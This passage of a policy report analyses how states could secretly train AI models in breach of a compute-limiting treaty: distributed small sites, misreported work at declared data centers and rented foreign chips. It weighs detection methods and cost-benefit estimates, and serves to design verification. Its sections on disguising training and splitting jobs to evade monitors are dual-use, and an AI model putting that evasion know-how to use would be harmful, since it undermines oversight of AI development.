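Capping connection speeds would make cheating much more expensive. At 10 megabits per second, the hardware for a 10^25 run would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. But the cap would have to apply to every home and business, and a government could exempt its own project. Monitoring traffic is less drastic but achieves little, because each site needs less than 40 megabits per second, below the average upload speed of an American household, and encryption hides the content.

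A chip registry is more promising, because a cheater that spreads its chips over many sites needs more of them to get the same result. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect chip tracking to keep working as sites shrink. How well tracking works depends on the size of the network, and so does the number of insiders.

| | 2 sites | 34 sites | 4,706 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 544 | 75,000 |
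| Random checks for a 90% chance of noticing the gap | 1.4 million | 85,000 | 610 |
| Assumed insiders | 15 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an insider exposes the project within two years | 9% | 30% | over 99% |

(Own calculations, for chips missing from a registry of 20 million and a 0.3% chance per insider per year. The staff numbers are guesses.)

A registry is the strongest countermeasure. It would quickly reveal that 75,000 chips were missing, but 32 missing chips could easily go unnoticed. To cover the chips that this route uses, it would also have to include the small sets that the reference agreement leaves alone, which would put a greater burden on universities and small companies.

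Location checks would help if most chips supported them. The verifier could then look for groups of small sites with the same owner, and treat it as a warning if many chips stopped responding. But most chips already in use lack the necessary mechanism, and a distributed run can combine old chips with new ones. Rahman also mentions a proposed mechanism that would allow fast connections only within approved groups of chips. This probably wouldn't stop distributed training, which was designed to work without fast connections.

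Many sites give whistleblowers and inspectors more chances to discover the training than a single hidden building would, and records or equipment at one site may lead to the others. But newer methods allow training to continue after some sites are lost, so inspecting one may only warn the operators of the rest. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation. MIRI concludes that a cheater is highly unlikely to keep such a network secret, assuming it would need tens of thousands of sites. That is plausible for a frontier-scale run, but it does not necessarily apply to a network of 34 sites.

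A verifier could also try to stop the methods from improving. *Article VIII* of a related draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, includes distributed and decentralized training in the research it restricts. The restriction would come too late for work already published, including the Covenant model, which anyone can download, but it could still prevent the advances that would make Rahman's larger cases practical.

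### Whether anyone could gather the chips

Epoch AI is more skeptical about scale. It agrees that training a frontier model over the internet is probably feasible, but in December 2025 it forecast that decentralized developers were unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. At the time, the largest completed decentralized runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models. The computation used in decentralized runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training.

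Epoch doubts that volunteers and small companies can sustain that growth. It first considers Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research. At its peak, Folding@home had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, though Kryś and colleagues caution that the real figure would probably be lower because AI training is a very different workload. Epoch also considers the Bitcoin network, whose equipment is worth around $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch concludes that today's decentralized networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

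The forecast is weak evidence about what a state could do, because volunteer networks have to persuade thousands of owners to lend their chips, whereas a government can buy chips, seize them or order its companies to provide them. Epoch also expects leading companies to avoid training over the internet because they can build data centers, which are more efficient. A state has the same reason to prefer a data center, and would train over the internet only if it expected the verifier to find a data center.

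The frontier is also the wrong standard for the reference agreement, which bans runs far smaller than those of the leading companies. The Covenant run was already within a factor of about two of the banned size, a gap that would close in about three months at the growth rate Epoch reports. A group of enthusiasts might therefore break the agreement before any state did. A verifier could have followed the Covenant run because the project recorded its participants' identifiers on a public blockchain, but a secret state network would not leave such a record.

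Looser agreements are harder to break this way but allow larger unregistered sites. Aguirre's proposal starts regulation at about 1,000 H100s. A hundred sites just below that size would need most of a year to reach the ban at 10^27 FLOP, even if splitting the work caused no slowdown. A cheater would risk detection through both the 100,000 missing chips and the buildings housing them, which would each draw nearly 1 MW.

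### Small sites or one hidden building

If a state hides the project, the chance of detection within two years is perhaps 10% for two sites (range 3–25%), 30% for 34 sites (10–65%) and 95% for several thousand (80–99%). These guesses depend heavily on the insider estimates above. Proving that the sites were connected could take longer than finding one.

The 34-site network is the most attractive of the three to a cheater, but a single hidden building still looks better. Suppose again that each tenfold increase above 10^24 FLOP has the same value, and that the penalty cancels one such increase. The expected gain is then about 0.27 of a tenfold increase for the 34 sites and 0.58 for a hidden building with 1,000 H100-equivalents that runs for a year. The order reverses if the verifier's chance of finding the building rises from 25% to more than about 40%. Better methods of finding buildings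 would therefore push cheaters toward small sites, so a verifier that invests in those methods should start registering loose chips at the same time.

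## Misreporting work at declared data centers

A state could cheat without hiding any chips by reporting them to the verifier, letting inspectors into the building and lying about what the chips are doing. Under the reference agreement, most of the world's AI chips would be at declared sites, where people would keep running existing models. A forbidden run could be small compared with this permitted use. For example, 1% of the chips at a declared site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

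### Four false declarations

An operator could declare a permitted training run but carry out a larger one. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token of data. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 700 billion tokens, and 1.2 × 10^24 to train on four times as many. On 1,000 H100s, the declared run would take about 9 days and the real one about 34 (own calculation). The 25 extra days of chip use would be only weak evidence of cheating, because an honest run that used its chips inefficiently would also take longer than expected. According to Baker and colleagues, predicting how efficiently a given job should run is an unsolved problem. Recomputing parts of the run would give firmer evidence.

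A state can also claim that chips used for training are running inference, which the agreement allows. Training repeats a cycle of computing and exchanging results, and this shows in the power the chips draw and the data they send each other. Training also changes the model's weights, while inference does not, so two copies taken a week apart should be identical if the declaration is true.

A developer might instead report one long run as several short ones, each below the limit. The weights would reveal this, since each "new" run would start with the previous run's final weights. An agreement could require every run to start from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce. However, honest developers often continue training an existing model, so the limit would also have to apply to the total computing used over a model's whole history.

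The remaining kind of false declaration is an incomplete chip inventory. An inspector could prove the inventory incomplete by finding one working chip whose serial number is not on it. A registry that tracks chips from the factory would show which chips should be at the site. Electricity use is weaker evidence, because 1,000 extra chips would raise the consumption of a 100 MW site by only about 1%.

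### Snapshots, records and recomputation

The usual approach to checking such declarations is based on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a scheme for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. The scheme combines evidence from the chip with a record kept by the developer.

Software built into each chip would pause the work at random moments and copy the model weights in that chip's memory. The operator would keep the copy, and the verifier would get only a hash, a short string computed from the data. Nobody can recover the data from the hash, but any change to the data produces a different hash, so the operator cannot later substitute another copy.

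The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including its settings, the data in the order used and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes of model weights. For each hash, the developer must produce a training record that leads to the hashed weights.

Inspectors then test the record. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so they repeat only a few stretches of training between saved versions and check whether they get nearly the same weights. The match is only approximate because tiny hardware differences build up. Once inspectors accept the record, they can read off the size of the run and the data it used.

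The scheme depends on false records being hard to make. A snapshot contains millions of numbers that follow almost entirely from the data and settings, so it should be very difficult to construct a different record that leads to the same numbers. Nobody has proved this. Researchers have already fooled an earlier method for proving who trained a model, and Shavit's scheme needs a stronger version, because a cheating state knows the true record and may be willing to use more computing on the forgery than on the run. Making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts would partly help, because they cannot yet know which weights the chips will record.

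Many chips already in use also lack the security features that the scheme needs. AI chips are also used for climate models and other scientific work, which leaves no training record to check, so Shavit would exempt some chips from logging at first. Under the reference agreement, these exemptions would have to be very small, because if 0.01% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents were exempt and ended up in one place, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks (own calculation).

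### How many chips to check

The sampling formula for missing chips also applies to chips that took part in a violation. If they make up 1% of a site's chips, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips involved and hardly at all on the size of the site. At the site with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to check 0.3% of the chips.

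A chip used in a training run helps inspectors only if it recorded a snapshot while working on that run. Shavit's example assumes one snapshot every ten days on average. The table applies that rate to a run of 10^24 FLOP at the same site.

| Chips used | Length of run | Chips holding a snapshot | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 100 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 945 | 315 |
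| 10,000 | 3 days | 2,500 | 120 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2,900 | 105 |

(Own calculations, at 40% of peak speed.)

A faster training run leaves evidence on more chips, so the cheater gains nothing by hurrying. Slowing down gives inspectors more time to find the evidence. A run on 100 chips lasts more than nine months, and inspectors who checked 300 chips a month would make almost 3,000 checks in that time. Shavit likewise finds that stretching out a run barely improves the chance of escaping detection.

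Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit is not evidence of a violation. The reference agreement allows earlier detection because it requires approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors can use a snapshot to show that an unapproved run broke the rules once it passes 1% of the compute at which runs are banned.

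A government could also spread a training run over several companies, each contributing a small share of its chips. Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as if they had one owner, which takes far more checks. He estimates that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The same method gives about 1.5 million checks a year for runs of 10^24 FLOP among today's 20 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1,500 inspectors. If each inspector cost $300,000 a year, the total would be about $460 million a year, less than 0.1% of the price of 20 million H100s (own calculations).

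### Six layers at a declared site

Shavit's scheme relies heavily on the chips themselves, which is only one of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. Three of the four subgoals described earlier concern declared sites, and all six layers can contribute to them.

Security features in the chip can log its work in detail, which could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But the verifier has to trust a chip that the other side, or a supplier under its influence, may have designed. Network taps are separate devices that copy the data passing between chips so the verifier can compare it with the declared work. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power, which the verifier uses to estimate a site's total computing and check whether the declared jobs account for it. Taps and sensors can be fitted to some existing chips, whereas replacing millions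 of chips would take years.

The other three layers (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) are easier to use at a declared data center than at a hidden one, because the verifier knows who the staff are and can interview them regularly. These layers also need no new technology.

The layers are valuable because they fail for different reasons. A flaw in the chips' built-in software could ruin every log at once, and loyal employees could keep a secret from an interviewer, but neither would change the reading of a power meter outside the chip. Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

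Taps and sensors, however, would both need a trusted set of computers to recompute declared work, so a cheater who compromised those computers might defeat both layers. Much of the equipment also does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress, so an early agreement would have to rely on people.

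### Telling training from inference

Most experiments so far address training falsely declared as inference. They rely on training using about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. Both run a forward pass, in which the model processes the text, but training adds a backward pass that works out how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass.

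*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that detects training from readings Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. The program used nine of these readings, recorded once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and correctly separated training from other work 98.2% of the time.

The researchers then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the program to catch them, over five rounds that covered 20 families of disguise. Against disguises it had not seen, the program was right 92.2% of the time on average. It did worst, at 43% to 87%, when the evader had studied an earlier version of the program. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch. The program detected at least 99.6% of it, but no test used more than eight chips.

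These results hold only if the operator cannot falsify the readings, but an operator who controls the chip's software could. The method is therefore unreliable against a state until chips have tamper-proof reporting.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe, which a verifier could supply itself, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings of 17 models and 25 other kinds of work, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. The four disguises they tested slowed training by 28% to 69%.

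Both programs learn from examples of training, so they may miss a new disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within three seconds. Its weak point is the set of recordings it learns from. If a permitted activity is missing, constant false alarms will usually reveal the mistake, but if the operator has corrupted the recordings, the detector may miss training without any warning. Inspectors can expose some of these failures, but not all, by testing the detector on work they know to be training. Kimpson used a very small model, with 168 million weights, and did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

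A probe on every chip would be expensive, so in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter for a whole site could detect training. When thousands of chips train together, they compute and exchange results in step, about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls at the same rate. This rhythm drifts, so the researchers used a method from sonar that tracks a tone as its pitch changes. A meter taking two readings a second is enough, though they tested the method only on simulated data.

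| Study | Equipment | Disguises tested | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from up to 8 chips | 20 families | 92% on average, 43% in the hardest family |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 4 | At least 99% for three; 48–88% for the other, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip | 5 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |
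| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole site | 8 | At least 87% of the best-hidden runs within a day |

(For the first two studies, the figures are for disguises that the detector had not been trained on.)

In small-scale training, the only disguise that worked against the simulated meter required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model, so even a cheater who escaped detection would keep only a quarter to half of the value of its chips. A disguise that works one day will probably work the next, so an 87% chance of detection in one day does not make detection nearly certain over a month-long run.

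In the simulations, the hidden run always took at least a fifth of the site's AI load. A violation of the reference agreement might take only 1%, so a verifier would want a meter on each row or rack of chips, which would require more equipment.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed detections. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly flags about 3% of honest activity, so judging 1,000 chips every 30 seconds would produce roughly 88,000 false flags a day. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip, and at that rate 1,000 chips would still produce 2,700 a day (own calculations). A large training run should make hundreds of chips look suspicious at the same time, so a verifier could ignore isolated flags. Nobody has yet measured how well this works in a real data center.

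### Recording traffic and recomputing outputs

Sensors show what kind of work chips are doing, but to find out which model they are running, the verifier needs the data going in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passes. The operator stores the data, and the verifier later picks hashes at random. The operator then has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it. By the same arithmetic as for chips, 3,200 such checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records.

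The device is meant to stop the results of a forbidden run from leaving the building unnoticed, though it would not stop the run itself. It works only if guards make sure that no data leaves by another cable, a radio link or a hard drive. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They have published only a design, so there are no results from tests against a deceptive operator.

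Slowing communication between racks could also make training impractical. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on ways to verify inference, estimates that chips in different racks exchange around 400 gigabytes per second during training, while a rack that only answers text requests could manage with 100 kilobytes per second. At the lower speed, sending one 10-gigabyte model update would take 28 hours (own calculation).

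But distributed training methods already reduce the need to communicate, and the post gives another reason for doubt. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computing goes into these attempts, which are inference, so a limit that doesn't restrict inference may barely slow this kind of training.

The post's author would trust such checks only if they met at least one of three demanding standards:

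- Declared work accounts for more than 95% of a site's computing or memory.
- Inspectors wipe the chips' memory every few minutes and reload the approved model.
- Recomputing outputs leaves less than 0.01% of the traffic unexplained.

Recomputation is the closest to existing practice. The verifier reruns a sample of requests on the declared model and compares the answers. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same request, so the check has to tolerate some mismatches. Prototypes tolerate mismatches amounting to about 1% of the traffic, a hundred times too much by this standard. The author knew of no prototype that met any of the three, but added in a later note that recomputation and the memory check were probably workable. No one has tested any of these proposals against an operator trying to deceive the verifier, and the author warns that better algorithms could defeat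 all of them.

### Trade and military secrets

Companies and governments can object that checks like these would reveal their secrets to a rival. A leading model's weights may be worth billions of dollars, training data and methods are trade secrets, and a site may also be used for military work. The verifier could be the intelligence service of the state that most wants this information.

A verifier could avoid measuring content directly, but physical signals from chips can still reveal it. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because they never access the weights or the data, though Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals revealed a model's structure, its weights and even users' text. Reading a whole site's power twice a second should reveal much less than probing one chip ten million times a second, so the verifier may have to accept coarser measurements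 than it would like.

The main reply to the objection about data is that inspectors never need to see it. Shavit proposes that they recompute training from the developer's data on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and that only the verdict leaves the cluster. Worried operators could also keep inspectors out of the building by removing the storage from chips and sending the chips to a neutral place for inspection.

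Neither side will trust a chip made by the other, which raises the question of who builds the verification equipment. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* presents a draft design in which each side relies only on processors it made itself, and the results are compared. Cankaya and colleagues add a passive optical splitter to the line that carries hashes to the verifier, so the operator can see everything that is sent and confirm that it contains only hashes.

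These replies are convincing in principle for commercial secrets. They are weaker for military ones, because even a record of when a site is busy could be informative, and a government may refuse to let any foreign device near its military computers. Exempting those computers would leave a large gap, as the arithmetic on exemptions showed. Shavit notes that states have accepted something comparable before, when Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in return for the same assurance. But an inspector learns little about how to build a missile by counting them, while someone who steals a model's weights can use the model immediately.

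Shavit observes that very strict verification may also make states less willing to comply. *A system overview* aims for verification equipment that costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors. It also calls for the parties to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, since a failed check might be due to cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray. Without such a procedure, a cheating state could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, and an honest state could be accused of cheating after a real malfunction.

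### Cost, detectability and payoff

Misreporting is cheap for a state that already owns a declared data center. At $38,000 to $62,000 per H100-equivalent, spread over an assumed five years of use, 1,000 chips cost $8 million to $12 million a year. A single run of 10^24 FLOP uses less than $1 million worth of chip time. The state doesn't have to hide a building or pay smugglers, and it can start the run within weeks.

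The payoff is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, the same as from a hidden site of this size. If the cheater had to use the disguise that worked against the simulated power meter, the payoff would fall to between 3 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP (own calculations).

The chance of detection depends almost entirely on which checks are working.

| Checks in place | Chance of detection within a year |
|---|---|
| Declarations, interviews and occasional visits | 30% (10–60%) |
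| The same, with a chip registry, random inspections of chip logs and power sensors on groups of chips | 75% (45–95%) |
| The same, with reliable recomputation of sampled work | 95% (75–99%) |

(Own estimates, for 1,000 chips at a site with 100,000.)

These figures are judgments. The sampling arithmetic alone would justify higher figures, but it assumes accurate logs, and researchers have tested the sensors only on a few chips or in simulation. The top of the range in the last row assumes that engineers will solve problems that are still open.

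Suppose again that each tenfold increase above 10^24 FLOP has the same value and that the penalty cancels one such increase. With only the weakest checks in place, the expected gain from a year's run is about 0.47 of a tenfold increase, compared with 0.58 for a hidden building of the same size. With the checks in the second row, it is clearly negative. A state project would therefore have some reason to prefer a hidden building even at the start of an agreement, and much more reason once the sensors and inspections worked. But an established AI developer would find a secret building hard to arrange without its government's help, so misreporting is the obvious way for it to cheat in the first years, before the technical checks are ready.

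## Renting computing power abroad

A state can also cheat outside its own data centers by renting chips in another country. It doesn't have to smuggle hardware or disguise a building, because the chips legally belong to a cloud company that may have thousands of other customers. The state uses them over the internet, often through an intermediary that signs the contract, so the foreign operator may not know who the real customer is. If the operator finds out, it may be willing to tell the verifier, whereas an operator working for the cheating state would not.

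### Hosts inside and outside the agreement

The risk of being caught depends on whether the state hosting the chips has signed the agreement. If it has, the chips are at a declared site, and the agreement's rules apply no matter who pays for the run. The cheater would have to get past the checks on declared work without controlling the site's staff or the chips' software.

A host state that is not a member of the agreement has no inspectors, and training above the limit breaks no rule there. The renting state is violating the agreement, but to prove it, the verifier must show that the customer was acting for that state, which is harder than finding an undeclared chip. The reference agreement restricts non-members' access to cloud services in member states, but that does not help when a member rents from a non-member.

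### How Chinese companies have rented restricted chips

Chinese companies already rent chips that American export controls prevent them from buying. In a 2026 report, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China bypasses the controls by using cloud services. The committee argued that the controls focus on where a chip is shipped and neglect who uses it.

The committee gives two examples, both from news reports. Alibaba was reportedly training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers to access Nvidia chips. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was reportedly using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. Those chips are equivalent to about 82,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in eight and a half hours (own calculation). Aolani's hardware had been worth about $100 million before the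 deal, so a supplier that checked its customers should have noticed an order some 25 times that size.

The US government has also alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips in data centers in East Asia, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

Renting appeared to be legal at the time. An American rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether this included selling the chips' computing power to such a company, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

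In November 2026 the bureau changed its position. It now says exporters already needed a license if, for example, a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data center's computing power, and it wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable, so the legality of deals like ByteDance's is in dispute.

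### The American rule of November 2026

The United States now restricts access to these chips through the cloud, though the House committee had earlier called such restrictions "non-existent". A Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center that gives a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies or companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. A data center that starts serving such customers later also needs a license. Those that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

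The rule separately requires a license for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

The bureau sets the threshold in its own unit of chip performance. TechCrunch converted it to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low for an export control, but it is too high for the reference agreement, because a customer renting 750 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 39 days (own calculation).

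The threshold applies to each data center, or to a group of "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. Data centers with different owners might not count as linked if only one customer's training run connected them. If they don't, a customer could rent just under the threshold from each of several data centers.

The rule also exempts data centers that provide computing only for recommendation systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees next. The supplier must report the arrangement, but someone would still have to check what the chips were doing. The rule covers exported hardware, so it does not seem to apply to chips that stay in the United States. The House committee had recommended separate restrictions on cloud providers there.

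Congress has not settled whether the bureau may regulate remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly give it that power. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate banking committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. A companion bill had been before the Senate since December 2025. Its sponsors argue that the 2018 export-control law does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

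The bureau had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority, and WilmerHale notes that the bureau's power to impose every part of the new rule is unclear. After the rule's release, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach this and other chip bills to the annual defense bill. As of the latest reports, the Senate had not passed the bill, which will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

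### Knowing the customer

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and governments have considered a similar duty for cloud providers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American providers to identify foreign customers and report those training large models. The department published a draft in January 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

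The November rule revives part of the idea by applying it to chip suppliers. They are expected to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers computing that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a violation.

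Nvidia says it will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use. Another American bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A treaty would need to make such reports compulsory, because providers usually lose the customers they report.

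Identity checks are weak against a state, which can set up a real company with real documents. According to the House committee, TSMC made nearly three million parts of AI processors for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that presented them as its own products and passed them to Huawei. TSMC knew its customer's name but not where the parts would go, and it now faces a possible $1 billion penalty. A small cloud company renting out a thousand chips would probably investigate its customers less than TSMC did.

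Providers can learn more from how customers use the chips. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) draws on earlier work by Lennart Heim and colleagues to list what a provider can see without reading a customer's data. The provider knows how many chips the customer reserved and for how long. For maintenance, it already records the traffic between servers, the data entering and leaving, and the energy used. Some providers also record how busy each chip's processor and memory are. Providers do not collect the customer's code, training data or settings. Chips could in principle certify facts about the code, data and settings without revealing them, but building in this feature would take two to four years.

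A provider can use the number of chips and the job's running time to calculate an upper limit on the FLOP it used, but cannot tell from this whether the job is part of a larger one.

### Splitting one job into many

Compute structuring means splitting a large computing job among accounts or providers, or disguising it, to stay below a reporting threshold. For example, a hundred jobs of 10^22 FLOP add up to a run of 10^24 FLOP. The name comes from finance, where people split large payments to avoid the reports that banks must file.

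Seferis and Fist distinguish three forms. In the sequential form, the customer trains the model in stages, each starting from the previous stage's weights. This is the easiest form because the training barely changes. In the parallel form, several accounts share one distributed training run. In the third form, masking, the customer disguises training as something else, such as answering users' requests or simulating the weather.

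The proposed detection method has two stages. The provider first compares each job with three thresholds: total computation, speed, and the bandwidth between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. The provider then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, combining those that follow one another and those that run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. If the combined computation or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, the suggested threshold for examining a single job is 10^24.

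The paper argues that masking cannot defeat this method because a customer can add activity, such as false internet traffic, but can't reduce the computation that training needs. The method produces more false alarms, which the paper considers acceptable because so few companies can afford to train a leading model.

The argument depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host a leading training run.
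- Providers can record the necessary measurements.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- The customer wants the model within about 18 months.

Shared reporting is the assumption furthest from being met. Seferis and Fist say providers do it only partially, and that the main obstacle is political because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure. Without shared reporting, a customer who splits work evenly among four providers looks like four customers, each with a quarter of the work. Kryś and colleagues agree that this parallel structuring would be hard to detect without shared information, and they warned in 2025 that work on customer identification was progressing too slowly.

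Even with shared reports, the method adds up jobs for each customer. If a state rents through ten companies with no visible connection, their totals stay separate until someone discovers the common owner. The method is also theoretical. Nobody has tested it on a provider's records, and according to the paper, the public data on cloud jobs do not represent the training of leading models.

Requiring providers to flag heavy users works much better for a high threshold than a low one. To stop anyone from completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than three years, a provider would have to flag customers who use about 2,600 H100s continuously. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, it would have to flag anyone using more than 26 (own calculations). Far more than ten providers have that many chips, and most customers using that many would be innocent.

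The paper counts its method as effective if it delays a cheater by three years or more, because by then the leading models will be more advanced. Under an agreement that halts progress for decades, a model three years late could still be well beyond what anyone else is allowed to build. But Rahman estimates that a secret run would be worth continuing for about two years, which suggests that few cheaters would wait three.

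Seferis and Fist identify only one failure, parallel training that needs very little communication. They thought this unlikely at large scale, partly because the experiments they cite covered models with at most a billion weights. The Covenant run has since trained a model 72 times as large over the internet. With its compression, each site would have sent roughly 100 gigabytes a day (own estimate), which is normal for a customer who handles video. Seferis and Fist also expected to recognize the exchanges by their regular timing, but Kryś and colleagues think a customer could probably disguise that pattern.

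Host states that share reports could therefore probably detect sequential jobs, since adding up one customer's jobs is simple. It is doubtful that they could detect parallel jobs run under different names.

### Cost and payoff

Renting is the cheapest way to get enough chips for one run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 hours of H100 time. At an assumed $2 to $4 an hour, the run would cost $1.4 million to $2.8 million, and renting a thousand chips for a year would cost $18 million to $35 million. Building a hidden site for a thousand chips would cost $40 million to $60 million. A state could start within weeks if a provider had chips available (own estimates).

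The computing payoff is the same as from a hidden site with as many chips. Little evidence exists on how much rented computing has helped developers so far. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told the House committee that computing abroad was probably one reason Chinese developers stay close behind American ones. He also listed smuggling, more efficient models and distillation, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

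The cheater also has to trust the provider and the host country. The provider can switch off the chips, and either the provider or the host's intelligence service might copy the model. A secret state project would find these risks hard to accept, but they would matter much less to a commercial developer used to renting or a small group that cannot afford its own chips.

### A host state that stays outside

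The table shows the estimated chance that renting a thousand H100-equivalents would be detected. It also shows the expected gain, using the same assumptions about value and penalty as for the earlier routes.

| Host state | Chance of detection within a year | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, with shared reports and full checks on declared work | 80% (50–95%) | −0.58 |
| Signed, but each provider checks only its own customers | 35% (15–65%) | 0.37 |
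| Not signed, but chip suppliers insist on customer checks | 25% (10–50%) | 0.58 |
| Not signed and does not cooperate | 10% (3–30%) | 0.89 |

(Own estimates. The gain is in tenfold increases of computing and uses the central chance of detection.)

A hidden building of the same size scored 0.58. Renting is a poor choice if every host state signs and shares reports. If one major host stays outside the agreement and refuses to cooperate, renting becomes more attractive than the hidden building, because the cheater can rent there however strict the other hosts are.

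The advantage of renting over a hidden building grows with size, because a large data center in a state outside the agreement doesn't have to be hidden. For 10,000 H100-equivalents, the chance of finding a hidden building was 55%, which gives an expected gain of about 0.4. If the chance of tracing a rental of that size to the cheater is 20%, the expected gain from renting is about 1.5.

The host would not need to be a leading AI power. With 1% of the world's computing power, about 200,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in three and a half hours and a 10^27 FLOP run in less than five months (own calculations). An outside host is therefore a serious problem even for the loosest proposals.

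The verifier's main leverage over such a host is the supply of new chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its rule, and it threatens them with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. The threat would be stronger under a treaty that both the United States and China had signed, because the host would have almost nowhere else to buy. But a cutoff wouldn't remove the chips the host already has. If 5% of them fail each year, about 60% would still work after ten years.

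## Gaining capability without a large training run

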